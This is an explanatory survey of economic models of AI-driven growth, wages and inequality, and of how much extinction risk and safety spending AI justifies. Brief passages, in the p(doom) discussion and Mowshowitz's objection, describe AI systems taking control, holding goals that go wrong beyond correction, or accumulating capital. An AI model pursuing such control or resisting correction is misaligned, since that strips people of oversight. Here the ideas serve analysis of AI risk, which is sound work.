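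With human researchers, the long-run growth rate is the return on research effort multiplied by population growth. If machines replace the researchers, research effort can grow with the economy. Better technology raises output, which funds more machines, which improve technology further. If the return is above 1, this loop makes growth accelerate without limit. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the loop can supply researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, explains that doubling labour and capital more than doubles output when combined with better ideas, but that until now nobody could manufacture more labour.

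The table gives estimates cited by Trammell and Korinek. The last column assumes that population grows by 1% a year and that production still needs people.

| Evidence | Return to research | Long-run growth before and after automating research |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1/3 | 0.33% → 0.5% |
| US economy, allowing for less able researchers as the field expands | 3/5 | 0.6% → 1.5% |
| AI software | above 1 | explosive |
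| Semiconductors | about 5 | explosive |

Evidence from the whole economy suggests that automating research alone would not cause explosive growth. The estimates for chips and software suggest that it would, but only if those industries can keep improving without much help from the rest of the economy. The chip estimate, for example, leaves out whatever chipmakers learned from other industries.

Automating production as well as research makes explosive growth much easier to reach. In a model with σ equal to 1 and fully automated research, growth becomes explosive when the return to research exceeds 1 − α, the share of income that doesn't go to capital. If the return is one-third, growth is explosive only if capital earns more than two-thirds of income from production.

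Even without an explosion, growth could be fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. The virtual researchers might then work out how to automate production.

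Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, AI systems that fully automate their own development might produce far better systems within months, even with no new chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a network of industries that use one another's discoveries. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity, where output becomes infinite on a particular date, within six years. Real output cannot be infinite, so the model must fail before that date.

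*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, finds almost no effect from research by 2030. Even in its most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI. Korinek worked on both papers, but their results differ because the models treat discoveries differently. In the Anthropic Institute's model, discoveries make people more productive but don't automate anything. The scenarios also set the pace of AI progress in advance, including any gains from AI improving itself, so the 0.6% figure is not evidence against a software explosion.

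### Why wages could go either way

Wages can rise even if the labour share falls. If output grows tenfold while the labour share drops from 60% to 12%, total pay doubles.

Suppose first that capital and labour are the only inputs, and that new machines add to the equipment people already use. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly, because people remain slightly useful in an economy full of machines. If they are perfect substitutes, wages grow only as fast as workers' own productivity.

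Wages can fall when robots compete with workers for equipment. An investor who could buy either a robot or a better truck for a human driver will choose the robot once it earns more, which leaves the driver less productive. In Trammell and Korinek's model of this case, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows faster than α/(1 − α) times the growth rate of robots' efficiency. If α is one-third and robots' efficiency grows by 10% a year, workers' productivity must grow by more than 5% a year for wages to rise.

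Scarce land and natural resources worsen the outlook for wages, because people and robots must share a fixed supply. If machines substitute perfectly for people and progress improves only machines, wages fall towards zero. But if natural resources earn 5% of income, wages still rise as long as σ, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, is below 20. A very small human advantage would be enough to keep wages rising, perhaps in childcare, religious services or sport, where customers may want a person. Nobody knows how large that demand would be.

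A higher average wage can also hide large losses for some workers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, are 11.5% lower, while other wages are 34% higher. Unemployment reaches 11.9% overall and almost 18% among cognitive workers. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten some of the jobs where wages rise.

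### Weak links and other brakes

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, although its user is not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to calculate and then act on the answer. Economists call such essential, slowly improving tasks weak links.

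Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, worked out how much they matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity between tasks, σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
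| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and at that value even infinite productivity has a surprisingly small effect. However, the formula holds the other tasks fixed, so it excludes any gains AI might bring by inventing robots.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, machines take over more tasks as ideas accumulate. If machines improve as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is about 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. In a version where people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. But in the slower simulation, this version looks almost the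 same as full automation for the next 75 years, so current data can't show whether the last few tasks can be automated.

The model's precise results rest on uncertain historical evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in past years, which they call a "heroic measurement". By those estimates, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

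Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones mainly about timing. In the version of Jones's paper it responds to, the fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040. The blog post predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner. Past growth rates can't settle this disagreement because it is about what AI will be able to do.

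Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring its dangers forward. Large gains require machines to take over almost every link, but a criminal can do great harm by breaking just one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

Natural resources are a weaker constraint for now. They earn less than 5% of income, and their share isn't rising. If it stayed at 5% after full automation, the earlier formula would still allow growth of almost 27% a year. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses. If energy use grew in step with output, a 5,000-fold expansion would take about 430 years at 2% growth but only 36 years at 27%, so explosive growth could reach physical limits within a lifetime.

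Research may also take time that more spending can't shorten. If each experiment depends on the results of the last, adding researchers raises the growth rate only up to a ceiling. Automation would help the economy approach that ceiling, and better computers might raise it. AI may also need new data from real factories, hospitals and offices, and this data accumulates no faster than the activity that produces it. Finally, companies may have less reason to innovate if rivals overtake each invention almost immediately.

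### Why forecasts differ so much

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has estimated that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Tom Davidson examined the possibility of explosive growth in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson saw a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100.

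Korinek and colleagues built their scenarios to make forecasts of growth under transformative AI comparable. The productivity gain from AI is roughly labour's share of income multiplied by the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of that work people actually do with AI, and the gain on each task.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
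| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with Epoch AI's GATE model and a later model by Davidson. Each of the three inputs is 2.5 to 3 times higher in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, and together they make the direct effect 20 times larger. GDP rises more than productivity because investors also build more capital.

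Over longer periods, the main disagreement is about whether the output from automation will fund further automation. Acemoglu estimates the cost savings from using AI in a limited set of tasks over ten years. In GATE and Davidson's later model, investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Anyone who thinks this loop will eventually reach almost all work should expect very fast growth at some point. Someone who thinks it will stall at physical work, or at jobs that need a person, can accept impressive progress in AI and still forecast growth close to Acemoglu's figure.

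### What the data from 2025 and 2026 show

AI has improved quickly at the work that matters most for the research loop. Trammell and Korinek cite the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of task AI systems can handle was doubling about every seven months. They also cite a March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research.

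AI use across the economy is much more limited. According to US Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues, 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for about 10% of that work, or 1.4% of all work. Given the gains per task they assume, this use would have raised productivity by only 0.25% to 0.4% in total, too little to stand out in national statistics.

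The stock of Nvidia computing power has more than doubled each year, but in 2024 all spending on information-processing equipment was still less than 2% of American GDP. William Nordhaus proposed several signs of an approaching economic explosion, such as faster growth and a steep rise in information technology's share of capital. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 show neither. The supply chains for robots and computers also show little sign that machines are close to reproducing themselves without much human labour.

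This evidence counts against the claim that an explosion has already begun, but it is a much weaker guide to 2030. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios all start from the same 2026 data and diverge almost entirely after 2027. An explosion that began inside AI laboratories might give little warning in economic data, which also makes the theory hard to test. Long-term interest rates offer a separate check, though, because they reflect what investors expect.

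### Who would own the machines

If workers lost most of their share of income, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel argue that inequality could then grow without limit. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because more capital made workers scarcer relative to capital, which raised wages and lowered returns. Full automation would remove that effect.

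Income and wealth are already very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

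Differences in saving would then widen the gap. If capital returned 30% a year, a family that reinvested 90% of its income would grow its wealth by 27% a year, and one that reinvested 80% by 24%. The first family's wealth relative to the second's would double roughly every 29 years. Charitable foundations that spend slowly would gain in the same way. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to bring modern equipment to workers who lack it.

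Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Without coordination, investors could build their next machines in countries with lower taxes. If new investment moves abroad, the low-tax country ends up with twice as much capital as the high-tax one in about a decade at a 5% return, or in a year at a 100% return. The tax would also reduce saving, which would permanently slow an economy that grows by building machines.

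The economist Tom Holden replied that consumption matters more than wealth, so governments should tax consumption instead. Trammell and Patel later added a note accepting that a flat consumption tax would be more efficient in a simple model, but pointed out that it would not stop ownership from concentrating. Which tax is better depends partly on whether great wealth would give its owners political power.

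Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds the premises implausible. They require that people keep control of far more capable AI systems and that property law survives that change. If AI systems could own property, they might end up with most of the capital. Trammell and Patel present their argument as exploring what follows if capital drives growth, so this objection limits its use as a forecast but doesn't show a mistake in the economics.

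Mowshowitz also doubts that extreme inequality would matter much if everyone were rich and safe. If output grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole world produces today, provided a government answerable to people could still collect it.

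## Deciding how much extinction risk to accept for AI-driven growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking for growth from AI that could make everyone rich. In one of the article's two models, society decides how long to run a dangerous AI. In the other, it decides once whether to adopt the AI or give it up for good. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper. According to Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024), Jones warns that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

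### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose an AI raises consumption by a rate g each year that it runs, and also creates an extinction hazard of δ a year. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Society picks T, and if it survives, everyone enjoys the new level of consumption from then on. The planner maximises

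e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Population and the discount rate only scale this up or down, so they don't affect the best T. Running the AI for another year costs a fraction δ of all utility, or δ × u(c). It also adds g × c to consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue until the two are equal, and dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) gives

v(c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and is about six today. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the right side is ten, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

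With today's consumption set at 1, v is 7c − 1 if γ is 2, and it reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. If γ is 1, v is 6 + log c, and consumption has to rise 55-fold for v to reach ten. By comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The row for a γ of 1.5 applies Jones's formula to a value of γ he didn't report.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
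|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a hazard of 2%, g/δ is five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should stop at once, whatever the value of γ. The threshold for stopping at once is a hazard of 1.67%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% hazards "completely made up", and nobody knows enough about AI risk to say whether it is above or below 1.67%.

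When γ is 1, making the AI safer can lead the planner to accept a higher total risk of extinction. At a yearly hazard of 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50% total risk, which is more than it accepts at a hazard of 1%. When γ is 2, the planner never accepts a total risk above about 5.4%, however low the yearly hazard, because extra consumption loses value too quickly.

People with different incomes would also disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a hazard of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most 0.8%.

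### The highest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's other model spreads growth over time and puts all the danger at the moment of adoption. People are born at rate b and die at rate m, so the population grows at b − m. Let D = ρ − b + m, the rate at which the planner discounts future utility after allowing for population growth. With today's consumption and population set at 1, the value of the future is

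U = ū/D − 1/((γ − 1) × (D + (γ − 1)g))

The ū/D term is what the future would be worth if everyone always lived at the ceiling on utility. The other term subtracts the shortfall, which shrinks when growth is faster. If adopting AI kills everyone with probability p, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − p) × U with AI exceeds U without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

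Jones sets ρ − b at 1%, mortality at 1% and ordinary growth at 2%, so D is 2%. If γ is 2, the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With 10% growth it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, so p*, the highest acceptable extinction risk, is 4.9%. Infinite consumption from the first day would raise the value only to 350 and p* to 7.1%. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves mortality, D falls to 1.5%, the future is worth 458, and p* rises to 29%.

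The rows for 1.25 and 1.5 again come from applying Jones's formula.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 40% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Jones concludes that society should be very cautious if γ is 2 or more. At Freeman and Groom's value of 1.25, the extinction risk worth accepting for growth alone is over three times as high as when γ is 2. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

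These limits assume that the loss from extinction is the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Suppose the end of humanity is an additional loss, as large as the value of the future without AI. With γ at 2, the limit for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, and the limit with halved mortality falls from 29% to 17%.

### Why longer lives outweigh riches

With γ at 2, infinite consumption would raise the utility of a year only from six units to seven, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of that gain anyway. Halving mortality raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, or from 50 to 67 after discounting, and each extra year brings almost the full seven units. Jones says longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk because both change how many years people live, not how much they enjoy each one.

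When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the planner has more to lose. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

This is because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, the world with AI has about 150 times as many people as the world without it. A planner who barely discounts the future and counts every additional life as a gain will accept almost any extinction risk for that growth. After discounting, the future is equivalent to 2,000 years with AI and 182 years without it.

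Jones argues that the constant birth rate isn't essential, and gives another example where a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner with no discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%. That is still enormous, but it also depends on the larger population. Births and deaths enter the formula for U only through b − m, so if people had fewer children as they lived longer, keeping population growth the same, the limit with halved mortality would drop from 29% back to 4.9%.

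The 29% limit can be justified without valuing the creation of extra people. A planner who cares only about people alive today, with pure time preference of 1%, reaches the same limit, because D is again 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. With no time preference, that planner's limit is about 52%. The 91% figure is much harder to defend, because it depends on both valuing extra people and applying almost no discounting.

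### When neither choice is safe for good

Both of Jones's models assume that giving up AI carries no existential risk, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stagnation can be dangerous. Jones also assumes that adopting AI carries no further risk once the gamble has succeeded. The next table shows that both assumptions matter, using 10% growth, γ = 2 and unchanged mortality.

| Lasting hazard | Highest acceptable one-time risk |
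|---|---|
| None with or without AI | 4.9% |
| 0.1% a year with or without AI | 5.0% |
| 0.1% a year, which AI would remove | 9.6% |
| 0.1% a year, which AI would introduce | 0.02% |

A danger that AI leaves unchanged hardly affects how much risk society should accept in launching AI. If AI would end the danger, society should accept about twice as much risk at launch. If AI would create a lasting hazard of just 0.1% a year, that hazard would cancel nearly all the benefit of faster growth, so society should accept almost no risk at launch.

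Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study dangers that appear after AI has taken over most important decisions. They consider the probability that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes control (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which start out right go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). The chance of doom is

p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

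For example, if the four probabilities are 80%, 50%, 30% and 30%, the chance of doom is 20%. Leaving out the later failure would lower it to 12%.

Growiec and Prettner's limits on acceptable risk are far stricter than Jones's. With γ at 2, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth from AI, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most about one in 100,000. With γ at 1, the limit is 45%. They attribute the strict result to "a realistic degree of risk aversion", but it depends at least as much on how they value life.

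Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 2, today's utility is then 99.998% of the maximum, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, that is $2.2 billion. Jones instead values a year of life at six times annual consumption, based on what people actually pay to avoid danger. Using his ratio with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates raises the acceptable risk to 7.8%, so their acceptable risk of one in 100,000 isn't good evidence that almost any risk is too high. Their point about later failures doesn't depend on that number.

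### The value of waiting

A risk below p* makes adopting AI better than never adopting it, but waiting may be better still. With γ at 2, 10% growth and halved mortality, p* is 29%. If the current risk is 20%, adopting now is worth 0.8 × 458 = 366, compared with 325 for never adopting. If ten years of safety work would halve the risk, waiting until then to adopt is worth about 394. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while risk can still fall, and that the cutoffs apply once it can't fall further.

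The economist Tom Houlden studied this option in a forum post extending *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Houlden first assumed that the economy grows at 2% a year while the AI is off, whereas Jones's first model assumes no growth without it. When γ is close to 1, this change cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, 10% growth from AI and a 1% hazard, the planner no longer uses the AI at all, unless it discounts the future by more than 7% a year. Jones's result of 4.5 years of use therefore depended on assuming no growth without AI.

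Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI-driven growth of 30%. Across the cases he tried, the pause's effect on the future's value ranged from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause helped only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9%. A planner with a high γ runs the AI for only a few years, so the pause has less danger to reduce.

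When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the original table suggested no pause in many cases. He corrected this on 14 August 2025 because the code had returned local optima instead of the best overall choice. With new code, a pause was worthwhile in some of these cases. For example, suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 2%, AI brings 30% growth, and each year of pausing cuts the hazard by about 10%. Under Houlden's equations, the best choice is then to pause for about 14 years and use the AI for six. The total risk is 1.5%, compared with 2.4% for using the AI immediately. Houlden notes that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research while it lasts.

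Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about the risks over time and chooses how quickly each sector should adopt the technology. In their model, adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time. Waiting is especially valuable when harm is hard to reverse.

Suppose people think it equally likely that a technology is safe or that it has a 10% yearly chance of causing a disaster. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 26%, and after 20 years to 11%. Sectors where failure would do more damage can then start to use it. This kind of learning works much less well for extinction than for accidents that society can survive, because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

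Acemoglu and Lensman also find that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly if it grows faster. This happens when the potential damage is large and a more productive system would do more harm if it failed. In Jones's stopping rule, faster growth never lowers the level of consumption at which society should stop, because the hazard stays the same however powerful the AI becomes.

### When people alive today should want superintelligence

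Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case for speed, based on the benefits of longer life. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to human extinction, considers only people alive now in this paper. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

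People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. With the same death rates, a 3% discount rate would lower the limit from 97% to 44%, because 1,400 years of life would be worth much less.

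Bostrom then assumes that safety work reduces the risk while people wait. About 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 19%. After that, more people would die of ordinary causes during another year of waiting than the added safety would save from a failed launch. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for this rate of safety progress.

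| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, extra years of life worth less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Under the last set of assumptions, people would still accept a risk of about 18% to 21% at launch in the three riskier cases.

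Safety work may progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the system is ready, then pausing before its full release. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20%.

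Safety tests would let developers decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In a scenario where the system is five years away, imperfect tests push the average launch from 1.5 to three years after the system is ready and lower the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, the tests bring the launch forward by two years because good results make further waiting unnecessary. Testing works only if developers are willing to act on bad results.

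Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. These risks are reasons to prefer a short, well-timed pause, though the paper doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. He argues that people care about future generations and humanity's survival, and that few would accept a large chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. A reply in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the interests of existing people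 could be one part of a broader moral view, and that working out what that part implies is useful.

Counting future people can change the best time to launch AI by decades. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the existential risks humanity faces while it waits. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity's future, so the relevant risk of waiting is the background hazard of perhaps 0.1% a year, instead of a 2.5% death rate. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 29 years, until it is below 1%, gives the best chance of long-run survival. Under Bostrom's simplest assumptions, people alive today would wait only eight months. A higher background hazard would shorten the 29 years, and Binder finds that risks of a few per cent can easily be worth taking for humanity. He also warns that developers who care mainly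 about their own survival would accept much higher risks, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner and wouldn't always reduce existential risk.

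## Deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk

Governments can also pay for research, testing and oversight that make AI safer whenever it arrives. Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI, and asks what share of income a society should spend on lowering the chance that AI causes extinction. He multiplies the risk by the value of life to find the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk, then adjusts for how much of it spending can remove.

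### From the value of life to a budget

At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, people could pay $5,000 a year over that time, or about 6% of American GDP per head.

That would be a fair price for removing the whole risk, but nobody can offer to do that. The best budget therefore depends on how the risk responds to spending:

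s/(1 − s) = E × p × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, p is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. E measures effectiveness: if safety spending rises by 1%, the risk falls by E per cent. For a quick estimate, Jones sets E at 0.01 and p at 1%. Dividing $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives a V of about 180, so

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

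The value of 0.01 for E is a guess, and the answer is proportional to E. The guess seems modest, since it implies that doubling the safety budget would cut a 1% risk only to 0.993%.

### The full model

E changes as spending rises, so Jones's full model specifies how much risk remains after society has spent a share s of its income for T years:

remaining risk = p × [1 − q + q × (1 − h)^(sT)]

No amount of money can remove more than a fraction q of the risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate a fraction h of that removable part. The model counts only people alive today. At baseline, p is 1%, q and h are both one-half, T is ten years and γ is 2. With these values, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

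| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

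More effective spending can lower the budget, as in the sixth row, because society needs less money to remove most of what it can.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small, hard to reduce, or both. Starting from the baseline, dividing either q or h by five brings the best budget to zero, as does setting the risk to 0.1%.

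Decades of evidence support estimates of the value of life, at least for small risks. Estimates of the size of the danger rest on expert opinion, and Jones chose 1% as a cautious figure. There is no evidence on the values of q and h, because nobody has ever spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety.

### A problem with the units

The large budgets also appear to come from a mistake in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. By the end of the decade, a typical person's remaining life is worth about 122 years of consumption, after allowing for the years already lived and for discounting. The reduction is therefore worth 0.0033 × 122, or 0.4 years of consumption, and society would be paying almost four times that.

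The draft's equation measures income by the decade but the value of life by the year, which makes life look ten times too valuable relative to income. Putting both in the same units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget is then 15.8% for an extinction risk of 10%, 8.3% for a risk of 5%, and zero for the baseline risk of 1%. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The other changes in the table also give a best budget of zero, except for counting a future generation, which gives 2.7%. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high.

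The quick estimate needs the same correction. Its 1.8% is the total spending over ten years as a share of one year's GDP, or 0.18% a year. The abstract of the published chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the conclusion that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. With consistent units and the other baseline values, justifying 1% a year requires a risk of about 2.6%, which is still below the 5% that the median AI researcher gave for the coming century.

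The right amount may still be more than zero. The full model assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth billion, but a neglected problem usually has some cheap opportunities. With a life valued at $10 million, an extra $1 billion of US spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about 1 in 10 million, so the best safety projects are worth funding if they are about three times as effective as that.

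### Current spending and the Covid comparison

Actual spending is far lower. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* relies on that estimate to put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. It also mentions $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. The total is almost certainly higher now, and a proper count would have to include work inside AI companies, where research on safety overlaps with making products reliable. But even the corrected quick estimate, 0.18% of American GDP, is about $52 billion a year, more than 500 times the $100 million figure.

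Jones uses Covid-19 to argue for a large budget. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a comparable effort to reduce it might be reasonable.

The comparison shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk of this size once they believe in it, but it is a much weaker guide to the right budget. Jones notes that the pandemic was short and that few people think the 4% was well chosen. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid entirely, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The 0.3% also reflects deaths that happened despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how much the precautions reduced the risk. And staying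 at home protected the person who did it, immediately and in a way anyone could understand, whereas money for AI safety buys an uncertain reduction in a danger nobody has yet seen, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Costing a package of measures

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of things the US government could buy, and ask whether the list passes the tests agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They give no weight to the loss of future generations. A government that treated extinction as an overwhelming moral loss would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this.

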